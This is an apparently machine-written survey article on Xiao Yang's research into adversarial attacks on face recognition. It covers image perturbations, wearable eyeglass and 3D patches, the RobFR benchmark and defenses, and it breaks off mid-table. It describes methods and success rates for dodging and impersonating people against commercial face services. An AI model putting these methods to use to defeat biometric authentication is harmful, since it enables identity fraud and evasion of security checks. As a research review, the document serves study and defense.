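# Xiao Yang's research on adversarial attacks against face recognition

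## How face recognition decides, and what an attack on it changes

Face recognition software compares images of faces to work out who someone is, or whether they are the person they claim to be. People use it to unlock phones, approve payments and pass border gates. Nearly all of it now runs on deep neural networks. A person can make these networks give a wrong answer by altering an image, sometimes too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the procedure an adversarial attack. The computer scientist Xiao Yang has worked on such attacks against face recognition, first with image files and later with objects that people wear in front of a camera.

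Yang received his doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing in June 2023, supervised by Jun Zhu. He lists his interests as deep learning and adversarial robustness, meaning how well models hold up under attack. He began his work on faces with defense. A 2019 paper, written with colleagues from his internship at Tencent AI Lab, dealt with face anti-spoofing, which checks that the face before the camera is a live person and not a photo, screen or mask. In 2020 he and his co-authors published patches that mislead face detectors, and the first version of RobFR, a benchmark for the robustness of recognition models. A 2021 paper applied the same techniques to privacy, altering people's photographs so that software fails to match them. Patches worn on the face came next, and then 3D-printed pieces, the subject of a 2023 conference paper. In October 2021, his team's "adversarial glasses" completed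 every challenge on commercial face recognition services at GeekPwn, a hacking contest. He has since co-written studies of vision-language models, which take in images and text together.

### From image to decision

Most of this work concerns face verification, which means deciding whether two face images show the same person. The other main task, identification, means searching for one face among many enrolled ones. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, describe the usual steps in verification. A detector finds the face in the image, and an alignment step rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors. Next, a deep neural network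 converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The last step compares the embeddings of the two faces.

No single number in an embedding corresponds to the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. What matters is distance. During training, developers adjust the network until photographs of one person produce embeddings that lie close together and photographs of different people produce embeddings that lie far apart. Many systems also normalise each embedding, scaling it to length 1, so that every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. Two points on a sphere can be compared by the angle between them, or rather by its cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they lie at right angles. They can equally be compared by squared distance. For normalised embeddings *a* and *b*, with angle θ between them, the two measures carry the same information:

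‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2 *a*·*b* = 2 − 2 cos θ

The system then needs a threshold, the similarity score above which it declares two faces the same person. If the system uses distances instead, the threshold is the largest distance it accepts for a match.

Yang and his colleagues test ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, with a threshold of 1.432 on the squared distance, which corresponds to a cosine of (2 − 1.432)/2 = 0.284. If photographs of two strangers have a cosine of 0.10, their squared distance is 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, which is above the threshold, so the system rejects the pair. If one of the two then alters their photograph so that the cosine rises to 0.35, the squared distance falls to 1.30, and the system accepts them as the same person.

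The attack has moved the attacker's embedding only slightly closer to the target's, from about 84 degrees away to about 70. Two copies of the same photograph would be at zero. The altered face is still a poor match for the target by the network's own measure, but it only has to pass the threshold for a match.

### What the attacker changes

An attack of this kind changes only the new image, while the network, the threshold and the stored photograph stay the same. The attacker's goal is either dodging or impersonation. Dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, stops the system from recognising the attacker. The two images show the same person, and the attacker pushes their embeddings apart until the distance exceeds the threshold. In impersonation, the attacker makes the system take them for a chosen other person by pulling the embeddings of two different people together. Researchers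 report the attack success rate, which is the share of test pairs on which the attack changes the system's decision as intended.

As an optimisation problem, impersonation means finding the altered image whose embedding is closest to the target's, within a limit on how the original may be changed. Dodging means finding the one whose embedding is farthest from the attacker's own, within the same limit. The limit may cap how much any pixel can change or confine the changes to one region of the face.

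The attacker still has to work out which pixels to change, and in which direction. Trying them one at a time would be hopeless, but there is a shortcut because a neural network is a long chain of operations that can be differentiated. In training, developers calculate how the error would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's internal weights, then adjust the weights accordingly. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate how the distance between two embeddings would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The result is the gradient, which contains one number for every colour value in the image. The number's sign shows whether raising that value would bring the embeddings together or drive them apart, and its size shows how strongly. The attacker changes the pixels a little in the useful direction, recalculates and repeats.

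The changes can stay faint because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. A small change to any one of them has almost no effect, but when all the changes shift the network's output in the same direction, their effects add up. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out, which is why ordinary grain in a photograph doesn't cause the system to mistake one person for another.

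An attacker needs the model itself to calculate the gradient exactly. An attack computed with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that outsiders seldom have such access, since companies rarely publish their models' parameters, so white-box results are best read as a measure of how fragile a model is in the worst case. Someone trying to fool a particular phone or access gate normally has to mount a black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see the model's internals.

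One way around this is to query the target many times and learn from its answers. The other is to compute the attack on a substitute model that the attacker can inspect, then try it on the target. How well the attack works there is called its transferability. An attack may transfer because networks trained on similar faces for the same task tend to become sensitive to some of the same patterns. But it fails if it exploits a quirk of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Much of Yang's work aims to make this second approach succeed more often. The approach suits phones and door locks, which typically report only yes or no and stop accepting attempts after a few failures.

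### Eyeglass frames

Wearable attacks of this kind go back to *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues put the adversarial pattern on eyeglass frames. People had already tried to fool face recognition with heavy makeup, glasses that emitted infrared light, and masks that copied the target's face. The paper's new idea was to compute the pattern from the recognition network's gradient, so that it misled the network without resembling anyone.

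When they altered whole faces in image files, every attack succeeded, and the average pixel on the face changed by only 1.7 units. But printing such a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would have hidden the pattern. They therefore stopped trying to make the changes faint. The frames covered about 6% of the image and could carry strong colours, since colourful glasses don't look suspicious. They computed each pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer so that it would still work after small changes of pose, and they favoured smooth patterns in colours that a printer can reproduce.

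Three of the researchers wore the eyeglass frames in white-box tests against two networks they had trained to recognise them. In five of the six dodging tests, the networks failed to recognise the wearer in at least 97% of the images. The sixth test reached 80%, and only with larger frames. Impersonation results varied more. Each wearer tried to impersonate two randomly chosen targets. Two of the six pairings succeeded in every image, two in about 88%, and two in roughly one in six. The researchers suspected that some people are hard for certain others to impersonate.

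They also tried a black-box version on Face++, a commercial service that returned its three most likely names with confidence scores. Using image files rather than worn glasses, they achieved all four impersonations they attempted, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries depending on the pair. For dodging, randomly coloured glasses fooled the service straight away on several images, without any optimisation. A dodging rate therefore means little without a comparison to the rate for ordinary glasses.

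These numbers can't be compared directly with Yang's. The networks in the 2016 tests picked the likeliest name from a fixed list of either ten or 143 people, instead of comparing pairs of images. Such a network has to match every face to someone on the list, even if the face resembles nobody on it. The tests also took place in a room without outside windows, with the wearers at a fixed distance from the camera and keeping a neutral expression. The paper shows convincingly that the attack is possible, but three wearers are too few to establish how often it would work.

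### Where the threshold sits

Sharif and colleagues also rescored the same photographs under a stricter rule, which accepted a name only if the network gave it a high enough probability. The two perfect scores stayed at 100%, but the two 88% scores fell to 75% and 48%, and the two low scores fell to zero. All four drops were due to the stricter rule, since nothing else had changed.

But a stricter threshold also rejects more genuine images. On the larger of the two networks, a threshold that gave 0.4% false acceptances still accepted 92% of genuine images. Raising the threshold until no false acceptances remained reduced that figure to 41%, which made the network useless in practice.

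Yang's papers set each model's threshold at the value that gives the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photographs. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person twice. Setting thresholds this way is a reasonable way to compare models on equal terms, but it treats the two errors as equally bad, and operators of security systems usually don't. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) charts each algorithm's false match rate against the threshold. This rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the algorithm wrongly accepts. Operators can choose the rate that suits their security needs and find the threshold that gives it.

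NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for online services that authenticate users. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported in 2023 that an earlier draft had tightened the figure from one in 1,000. Every demographic group must meet the requirement under the same fixed threshold. Since false match rates differ by ethnicity, age and sex, an operator has to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, so the system is stricter than required for everyone else. NIST accepts that this will turn away some genuine users, who can usually try again.

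LFW is too small to show whether a threshold meets that standard. It has 3,000 pairs of different people, so a single false match gives a rate of one in 3,000. Even zero false matches would leave the true rate uncertain. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a re-evaluation of attacks meant to protect people's privacy, found no false matches among 300 pairs on Amazon's Rekognition service, which showed only that the true rate was probably below 1.22%. The same calculation for 3,000 pairs gives an upper bound of about one in 800. An LFW threshold may be looser than the one a bank would use, or about the same for a very good model, but the LFW score can't show which.

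A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. If the ArcFace threshold in the earlier example rises from a cosine of 0.284 to 0.40, the impersonation that reached 0.35 fails. But a dodging attack that only lowered the similarity between two photographs of the same person to 0.38, and so failed at the old threshold, now succeeds. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* measured this effect on Rekognition, which scores similarity from 0 to 100. When the threshold went from 10 to 90, the success rates of two existing dodging attacks rose by 13 and 25 percentage points. Impersonation rates at LFW thresholds may therefore overstate the danger to a deployed system with a stricter threshold, while dodging rates may understate it.

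Impersonation can succeed even at a strict threshold. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly tested medium-security settings, and reports impersonation success above 92% against Rekognition at a threshold of 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement. The attack used up to 100 queries per identity and relied on the confidence scores that the service returned. A phone that only accepts or rejects a face gives an attacker much less information, so the result doesn't apply to an attack that has to transfer from a substitute model.

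Testers measure the false match rate using what the standards call zero-effort impostors, people who present their own unaltered faces, and count how often the system mistakes them for someone else. NIST states that the rate does not account for active impersonation, and gives this as one of its reasons for restricting biometrics. Its guidelines allow a face match to count only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a registered device, and require the system to include anti-spoofing checks.

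## Measuring the robustness of models and commercial services to altered images

By 2020 researchers had fooled many face recognition models, but each team used its own attacks, photographs and limits, so it was hard to tell whether some models resisted better than others. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (2020), Yang, Yang and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on 15 ordinary models. Their 2021 revision added nine models with defenses and two commercial services, and named the benchmark RobFR. All the attacks alter image files, so the tests don't cover attacks by a person in front of a camera.

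### What RobFR measures

Four of the 15 models were public releases: FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The team trained the other 11 on the same collection of photographs, which let them vary one thing at a time. Seven of these share a loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training, but differ in architecture, the size and arrangement of the layers. Five use the IResNet50 architecture with different loss functions, and one model belongs to both groups.

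In each test, the attacker alters only one photograph of a pair and keeps the size of the change at or below a limit, ε. RobFR measures that size by either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any colour value in the image, or the scaled ℓ2 norm, which is the root mean square of the changes across all colour values. Both are given in grey levels, the steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for each colour value.

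An attack's success rate depends heavily on ε, since almost any model fails if the limit is large enough. The team therefore also searched for the smallest change that flipped the model's decision for each pair, and reported the median. A median of 1.5 means that the decision flipped for half the pairs with a change of 1.5 grey levels or less.

### How little it takes

The 15 models judged between 98.2% and 99.7% of unaltered LFW pairs correctly. The team then attacked each model with full knowledge of it, using the basic iterative method, which follows the gradient in repeated small steps. Measured by ℓ∞, the median change needed to flip a model's decision was between 1.06 and 1.78 grey levels for dodging and between 0.77 and 1.41 for impersonation. Measured by ℓ2, every median was below 1. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so an attacker would have to round some of these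 changes up, but a change of one or two levels out of 255 is still too faint to see.

| Model | LFW accuracy | Dodging (grey levels, ℓ∞) | Impersonation (grey levels, ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| IResNet50, softmax loss | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
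| IResNet50, AM-softmax loss | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| IResNet50, CosFace loss | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |

Accuracy did not reliably predict robustness. SphereFace made the most mistakes on clean photographs, but an attacker had to alter an image more to impersonate someone on SphereFace than on ShuffleNetV1.

The team concluded that architecture matters more than the loss function, and the figures support this by a modest margin. The impersonation medians run from 0.77 to 1.41 among the seven models with the same loss function, and from 0.92 to 1.41 among the five with the same architecture. The paper also reports that the IResNet50 models beat the lightweight ones in every white-box setting, which isn't quite right because the AM-softmax version did slightly worse than MobileFace, a very small network, at both dodging and impersonation. Even the most robust of the 15 models could be fooled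 by changes of under two grey levels, so picking a better architecture would not be enough to defend a system.

### Hiding parts of the face to make an attack transfer

Attacks computed with the basic iterative method transfer poorly from a substitute model to other models. A variant with momentum, which lets earlier gradients influence each new step, transfers better but needs slightly larger changes to the image in white-box tests (1.62 grey levels instead of 1.53 for dodging ArcFace).

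Yang and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph most influenced each model's output and found that face recognition models relied on different parts of the same face. This makes attacks harder to transfer between models, because an attack that concentrates on the region one model uses may barely affect a model that uses another. The obstacle seems particular to faces, since ordinary image classifiers generally rely on similar parts of an image.

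Yang's team developed landmark-guided cutout to keep an attack from depending on any one region of the face. Each time the attack calculates a gradient, it first blanks out small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks, such as points near the eyes and nose. Because different key regions are hidden at different steps, the attack has to spread its changes over the face. The squares don't appear in the finished image. To check that the landmarks mattered, the team compared the method with one that hid the same total area at random. The landmark version transferred better to other models for both dodging and impersonation, and it also improved other attacks when combined with them.

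Attacks transferred most easily between models with similar architectures or loss functions. Transfer was weakest with FaceNet, whose architecture and training differ most from the others. Yet FaceNet was among the easiest models to dodge in the white-box tests, where the attacker has a copy of the model, so a poor result in those tests does not always mean that a model is easy to attack without a copy.

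The team also used the four public models to create altered images, then sent them to face recognition services run by Microsoft and Tencent without knowing how either worked. Microsoft's service gave the wrong answer in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's was more robust, but the team still did not consider it reliable. The team set both services to the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on LFW, so a customer with a stricter setting could expect fewer successful impersonations and more successful dodging. The results date from 2021, and either company may have replaced its model since.

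### Is impersonation harder than dodging?

RobFR lists among its findings that impersonation is harder than dodging, but its white-box results mostly show the opposite. For every ordinary model except FaceNet, impersonation needed a smaller change to the image than dodging did, across all the attacks and measures of size the team used.

Thresholds probably explain part of this. The ones that work best on LFW correspond to cosine similarities between 0.16 and 0.46, and at the lower end an impersonator's image needs little similarity to the target's to match. Thresholds can't fully explain it, though, because the AM-softmax model has the strictest one and impersonation was still easier than dodging against it.

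The statement does hold for Microsoft's service, the defended model that randomly resizes and pads each image, and most of the adversarially trained models. For black-box attacks, a plausible reason is that dodging succeeds if the embedding moves far enough in almost any direction, whereas impersonation has to move it towards one particular point. An attacker with access to the model can calculate the direction to that point, but a direction calculated on a substitute model may lead somewhere else in the target model.

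*Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020; published at ICCV 2021) describes a way to protect people's privacy by altering their photographs so that face search fails to name them. The method moves a photograph's embedding away from its owner's and towards that of whichever of ten stand-in identities works best. An optional term keeps the picture looking natural but weakens the protection somewhat. The team masked photographs of 500 people and searched for them in a gallery of about 10,000 images. When they knew the model, protection succeeded more than 95% of the time. On models they hadn't used to compute the mask, the owner was no longer the top match in about 80% of cases on average, but a stand-in was the top match in only about 32%, and the owner was still among the top five in about 30%. Tencent's face search service correctly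 identified all 20 test photographs before masking. After masking, a stand-in came first for six of them and was in the top five for 16.

### What happens before the image reaches the network

Newer tests have varied the software that finds and crops the face, which RobFR kept fixed and which an attacker may not know. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) isolated the face detector's effect by using RobFR's ArcFace model both to compute dodging attacks and to test them, changing only the detector. Nearly every attack succeeded when the detectors matched, but the success rate fell to 22% in the worst mismatch. However, attacks computed for MTCNN, a very common detector, still succeeded at least 98% of the time when the target used RetinaFace, another common one. The drop in success depends on how differently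 the two detectors crop the face.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* found a more general problem in research on privacy protection. Most of the 13 methods it examined had been tested on whole photographs or rough crops, while deployed systems align the face first. When the same altered files went through a realistic pipeline, the success rate of the momentum attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The attack's pattern is so fine that resampling the image disrupts it, and a shift of half a pixel caused a drop of up to 55.5 percentage points. On three newer models not used to compute the attack, the same files lost between 90% and 98% of their protection.

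Yang's identity masks fared better than the rest. His team had aligned the faces in their original tests, and the usual test understated the masks' protection by 25.2 points. RobFR also aligned its faces and calculated a separate threshold for each model. However, its attacks altered the cropped face directly, so the pattern reached the network with little disturbance. Someone who uploads an ordinary photograph has a harder task, unless they allow for alignment when computing the attack. Doing so recovered between 24 and 58 points on a commercial service and three unfamiliar models.

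### Defenses and what they cost

The easiest defenses to apply are input transformations, which process every image before recognition to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Examples include random resizing and padding, JPEG compression, and blurring. They need no retraining, but they only help if the attack relies on fragile detail. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on two attacks that edit a face's apparent age, pose or expression. The filters raised the share of correct decisions by up to 31.5 points against one attack, which also leaves faint pixel patterns, but by at most six against the other, which doesn't. The attacker didn't know about the filter in either case, and one who did could take it into account when designing the attack.

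Adversarial training changes the model instead. At each step of training, an attack alters the images within a set limit, and the network then adjusts its weights to handle the altered versions correctly. With *x* for a training image, *f*θ for the network with weights θ, δ for the change and *L* for the loss, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

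where *y* is the person's true identity. The inner part finds the worst change the limit allows, and the outer part trains the network to withstand it. RobFR tested several versions, including the standard one, PGD-AT. The median flipping change rose from between one and two grey levels to about 10. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and a limit of eight levels would therefore fail on more than half the pairs.

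The defense lowered accuracy on LFW to 91.3%, or about 520 wrong decisions on the 6,000 standard pairs, compared with between 18 and 108 for the ordinary models. Few operators would accept that many errors with everyday users to stop an attack that most of those users will never attempt.

RobFR's adversarially trained models resisted the newer attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), which produces a new face instead of slightly altering an existing one. A model with a mathematical guarantee against small changes did not resist it, presumably because a newly generated face isn't a small change.

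It is harder to tell whether the drawbacks of adversarial training have shrunk. Kilany and Mahfouz report that it still often lowers accuracy on clean images, though newer variants lose less. It also takes longer than ordinary training, and a model trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to others. The most encouraging recent result comes from Shapira and colleagues, who retrained existing models on a mixture of clean photographs, edited faces, and edited faces with faint pixel changes added. Their ResNet model accepted 99.1% of clean same-person pairs from LFW before retraining and 99.5% after. The test used only 216 pairs, so the difference is a single pair, but there was clearly no large loss.

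The gain in robustness was partial. Under the strongest edits, which also made it hard for people to recognise the faces, the share of correct decisions rose from 39.5% to 50.7%. Under milder edits it rose from 70.8% to 84.3%. On a second set of photographs, it barely improved under the strongest edits, from 34.6% to 35.3%. These tests measured resistance to edits of attributes such as age and pose, and their clean score covers only pairs showing the same person, so the 99.5% can't be compared directly with PGD-AT's 91.3%. The results show that a model can now gain some robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that it can withstand a change of 10 grey levels on RobFR's test and still get 99% of ordinary pairs right.

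## Wearable patches and a simulator for testing them

To fool a face recognition camera, an attacker has to wear the adversarial pattern, usually as a visible patch confined to one region of the face, such as an eyeglass frame. If the target is a phone or an access gate, a patch developed on a substitute model also has to work on the device's own model.

### Patches made of facial features

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presented GenAP, a method that makes patches transfer more often. Yang is not an author of the paper, but two of his regular co-authors, Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu, are, and his own later attack builds on it.

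Patches computed pixel by pixel from the gradient nearly always fool the substitute model but often fail on other models. The team concluded that these patches overfit the substitute, relying too much on its quirks. When the team let the pixels change more, success on other models first rose and then fell. Success also depended heavily on the starting point, rising on CosFace from 36.75% to 49.75% when the team started from the target's face instead of the attacker's and changed nothing else.

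GenAP doesn't adjust pixels directly. It uses a generative model trained on photographs of faces, and searches the model's latent space, the compact set of numbers from which it produces an image. With *g* for the substitute model, *h*(*z*) for the image generated from the numbers *z*, and *x*ₜ for the target's photograph, impersonation becomes

min over *z* of ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*ₜ)‖²

where *x* is the attacker's photograph with the patch region filled in from *h*(*z*). The patch can now contain only what the generator can draw, such as eyebrows of a certain thickness or eyes of a certain colour. Xiao and colleagues expected different recognition models to respond to facial features in similar ways, even where their responses to arbitrary patterns have little in common.

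They tested this on 400 pairs of different people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity photographs. They added the patches digitally, in the shape of an eyeglass frame, and used ArcFace as the substitute model. Aliyun, like Face++, is a commercial service.

| Impersonation patch | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same region copied from the target's photograph | 37.00% | 30.00% | 24.25% | 9.00% |
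| Pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 36.75% | 27.25% | 19.00% | 6.50% |
| Pixels, starting from the target's face | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.50% |
| GenAP | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.00% |

GenAP clearly beats the standard pixel method, but that is a weak baseline, since pasting in part of the target's photograph worked at least as well. GenAP's advantage over the better pixel version is 8.5 points on CosFace and 9 on Face++, but this advantage disappeared in most of the CelebA-HQ impersonation tests that used FaceNet as the substitute. In those tests, GenAP succeeded on CosFace 24.5% of the time, compared with 33% for the better pixel version.

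The best evidence for the explanation comes from varying the generator's training. Patches from a generator with random weights fooled CosFace 1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a generator trained on cars and 58.25% for one trained on faces. The car generator's patches fooled ArcFace, the substitute, 98.5% of the time, so the search had worked, but few of them transferred to CosFace. Training on faces wasn't enough on its own, because the latent space also has to be flexible enough to contain an effective patch. Patches from ProGAN, an older face generator, fooled CosFace only 23.75% of the time and the substitute about two thirds of the time.

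The gains were larger for dodging, where success on Face++ rose from 16.25% to 79.75%. This increase is harder to interpret because GenAP could replace the whole patch region, while the pixel method could change each pixel's value only by a limited amount. Some of the gain may come from hiding more of the attacker's face.

In a small physical test, one volunteer wore eyeglass frames computed for three targets, and the team compared 100 video frames per target with the target's photograph. Each target was tested on CosFace and FaceNet, and the GenAP glasses gave a higher average similarity than the pixel-based ones in five of the six comparisons. The paper reports these similarities instead of success rates, so the test shows that some of the effect survived printing and photography, but not how often the volunteer would have passed as the target.

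Later work has also tackled overfitting by varying the substitute model. Kilany and Mahfouz describe Diverse Parameters Augmentation, which computes an attack on several versions of the substitute, saved during training runs with different starting weights. A pattern then gains little from exploiting a peculiarity of one version. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), which cites GenAP, presents another way to make physical patches for models whose internals the attacker can't see.

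### A simulated face under controlled conditions

Tests with one volunteer are hard to compare between laboratories because the wearer, camera, lighting and printing all differ, and any of these could account for a better result. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proposed running most of the comparison on simulated faces instead.

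Their simulator starts from a single photograph. It searches a generator's latent space for a 3D face whose front view matches the photograph in both pixels and embedding. Without the embedding match, a recognition model might not identify the rebuilt face as the same person, even if it looks right to people. The team chose this kind of generator over a 3D morphable model, a statistical model that describes a face's shape and texture with a few hundred coefficients, because morphable models produce faces that look less like photographs and lack details such as hair. The simulator then paints the patch onto the face's surface, renders the face under set poses and lighting, and passes each picture to the recognition model.

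The protocol uses 200 faces from LFW and CelebA-HQ. Each face has 188 images: 30 with the head tilted up or down by up to 15 degrees, 30 with it turned sideways by up to 15 degrees, 20 with light from different directions, and 108 that combine all three kinds of change. The protocol tests every attack on the same 37,600 images.

Yang's team also used the simulator to compute patches. Their attack, Face3DAdv, looks for a patch that works on average over many poses and lighting conditions. With *R*(*t*; *V*, *L*) for the picture of a face with surface *t*, seen from viewpoint *V* under lighting *L*, and *f* for the model used to compute the patch, impersonation means finding

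min over *t* of the average over *V* and *L* of ‖*f*(*R*(*t*; *V*, *L*)) − *f*(*x*ₜ)‖²

while changing only the patch region. One version adjusts the pixels of the surface, and the other searches a latent space as GenAP does. Earlier attacks had averaged over rotations and shifts of a flat image, which don't reproduce the way a patch bends and foreshortens on a turning head.

Face3DAdv also samples more often from the conditions where the patch performs poorly. It picks each condition with a probability proportional to e raised to the squared distance between the embeddings. If the squared distance is 1.3 in one pose and 1.8 in another, the harder pose is about 1.65 times as likely to be picked. This preference is mild, which may explain why the rule adds so little. For patches computed on CosFace and tested on ArcFace under changes of tilt, it raised the success rate from 39.12% to 40.06%.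 Across the nine combinations of model and condition that the team tested, the largest gain was 2.3 points, and two results fell slightly.

The table shows impersonation on LFW with eyeglass patches computed on ArcFace. "Combined" means that tilt, turn and lighting all vary.

| Attack | CosFace, tilt | CosFace, turn | CosFace, lighting | CosFace, combined | ArcFace, combined (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
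| Pixels, flat-image changes | 16.16% | 17.53% | 17.67% | 6.78% | 73.73% |
| Face3DAdv, pixels | 17.23% | 21.33% | 22.86% | 7.73% | 80.88% |
| GenAP | 27.87% | 37.80% | 41.10% | 14.89% | 68.68% |
| Face3DAdv, latent space | 32.29% | 42.27% | 47.10% | 19.69% | 84.08% |

On CosFace, combining the changes cut the black-box success of GenAP and the stronger version of Face3DAdv by more than half compared with changing only the wearer's angle or the lighting. A patch that works well when the wearer faces the camera in good light can therefore fail most of the time after quite modest movements. On FaceNet, however, the same Face3DAdv patches succeeded in about 32% of images whether one condition varied or all three did.

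The table also shows how much each of the two ideas in Face3DAdv contributes. Under combined changes on CosFace, adding 3D conditions to a pixel patch gained about one point, while moving the 3D attack from pixels to a latent space gained 12. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar models thus comes from using a latent space, the idea Xiao and colleagues introduced. Yang's 3D conditions matter more when the attacker knows the model. In that setting, they raised GenAP's result from 68.68% to 84.08%.

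Placement also made a large difference. Face3DAdv patches computed on CosFace and tested on ArcFace under changing light succeeded 49.10% of the time when they covered a face mask but only 12.24% of the time on a hat. The team attributes this gap to the hat's less prominent position in the face image.

Dodging rates were much higher, and some rose under the harder conditions. The weakest pixel attack computed on ArcFace dodged CosFace in 65.19% of tilted images and 85.10% of the combined ones. A plausible reason is that awkward poses and lighting already make two images of the same person less similar to the model, so the patch needs to add less difference. As with the glasses of Sharif and colleagues, the dodging rates need to be compared with the failure rate without the computed pattern.

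### The test with five volunteers

To find out whether the simulator reflects reality, Yang and colleagues asked five volunteers to impersonate people from LFW while wearing printed glasses. The volunteers reproduced some of the simulated poses and lighting, and the team tested the resulting images on CosFace.

Face3DAdv succeeded in 64.62% of images under changes of tilt, 69.37% under turns and 72.40% under changing light. GenAP reached 42.43%, 53.50% and 57.70%. The team also ran the images through a commercial liveness detection (face anti-spoofing) service. Images made with Face3DAdv passed 85.52% of the time, and those made with GenAP passed 5.11% of the time. The team measured attacks on face recognition and liveness detection separately, so the figures don't show how often a wearer would fool both at once.

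The paper names CosFace as the target but doesn't say which model the patches were computed on, so it's unclear whether the volunteers' success rates of 65% to 72% come from a white-box or a black-box attack. In the simulator, on LFW, the latent-space version of Face3DAdv succeeded on CosFace in 87% to 99% of images when computed on CosFace itself (white-box), and in 32% to 47% when computed on ArcFace (black-box). If the volunteer test was black-box, the patches worked 25 to 32 points better on real people than in the simulator, which would be odd, since printing and wearing a patch normally weaken it. If it was white-box, they did 23 to 29 points worse, as expected. CosFace was also the white-box model in several of the paper's other experiments. The test was therefore probably white-box, although five volunteers paired with unusually easy targets could also have produced high black-box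 rates. The volunteer results are not reliable evidence of the success rate against an unfamiliar system.

The test suggests that the simulator is useful for ranking attacks and conditions. Face3DAdv beat GenAP both in simulation and on real faces, and tilting the head weakened both attacks the most, while changing the light weakened them the least. The team goes further and concludes that the simulator approximates physical performance well, but the success rates don't match on either reading. Under changing light, the two attacks were within half a point of each other in the white-box simulation but almost 15 points apart on the volunteers.

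Five volunteers is also a very small sample. Images of the same wearer and target tend to succeed or fail together, so a single difficult pairing could move the overall rate by up to 20 points, about as much as the gap between the two methods. The volunteers' results cover tilt, turning and lighting separately, but not the combined changes that were hardest in simulation. A more direct check would compare each volunteer's real success rate with the rate for that person's own simulated face.

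The journal version, *Face3DAdv* by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. Its new title puts the attack first and no longer mentions evaluation. Yang's next paper on physical attacks, *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), lists Face3DAdv among the attacks that researchers had not tested on commercial recognition systems.

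### Defenses that take more than one look

A patch is visible, so a defender can search for it. PatchZero and SAC try to locate the patch and remove it before recognition. *IAP* (2025) describes recent defenses as focusing on regions that stand out, and presents an attack whose patches are meant to be hard to see. If such patches work on faces, they would be harder for these defenses to find.

Yang has also worked on a defense that doesn't depend on finding the patch. Most defenses use a single image, but the system described in *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), called EAD, uses several. After each view, EAD updates a running summary of what it has observed and produces a new embedding. A second component uses the summary to choose where to point the camera next, and is trained to pick the view that most reduces uncertainty about who the person is. An adversarial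 pattern therefore has to keep misleading the model as it collects more views.

The team trained EAD on patches of random noise instead of real attacks so that it wouldn't become tuned to one attack method. They tested it on faces rebuilt in 3D from CelebA photographs, with white-box patches covering 8% of the image. They measured attack success on 100 pairs and ordinary accuracy on 2,000. They limited the camera's movement so that EAD couldn't succeed just by turning until the patch was out of sight.

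Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* that EAD greedily picks whichever next view looks most informative, and often returns to views it has already had. Their successor, REIN-EAD, learns by trial and error to choose a whole sequence of views that leaves the least uncertainty at the end. It takes up to 16 steps, compared with four for EAD, and no longer needs a simulator through which gradients can be calculated. The table compares its results with those of the older defenses. "Worst case" covers attacks designed with the defense in mind.

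| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Face3DAdv, impersonation | Face3DAdv, dodging | Worst case, impersonation | Worst case, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 89.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PatchZero, trained on noise | 87.6% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
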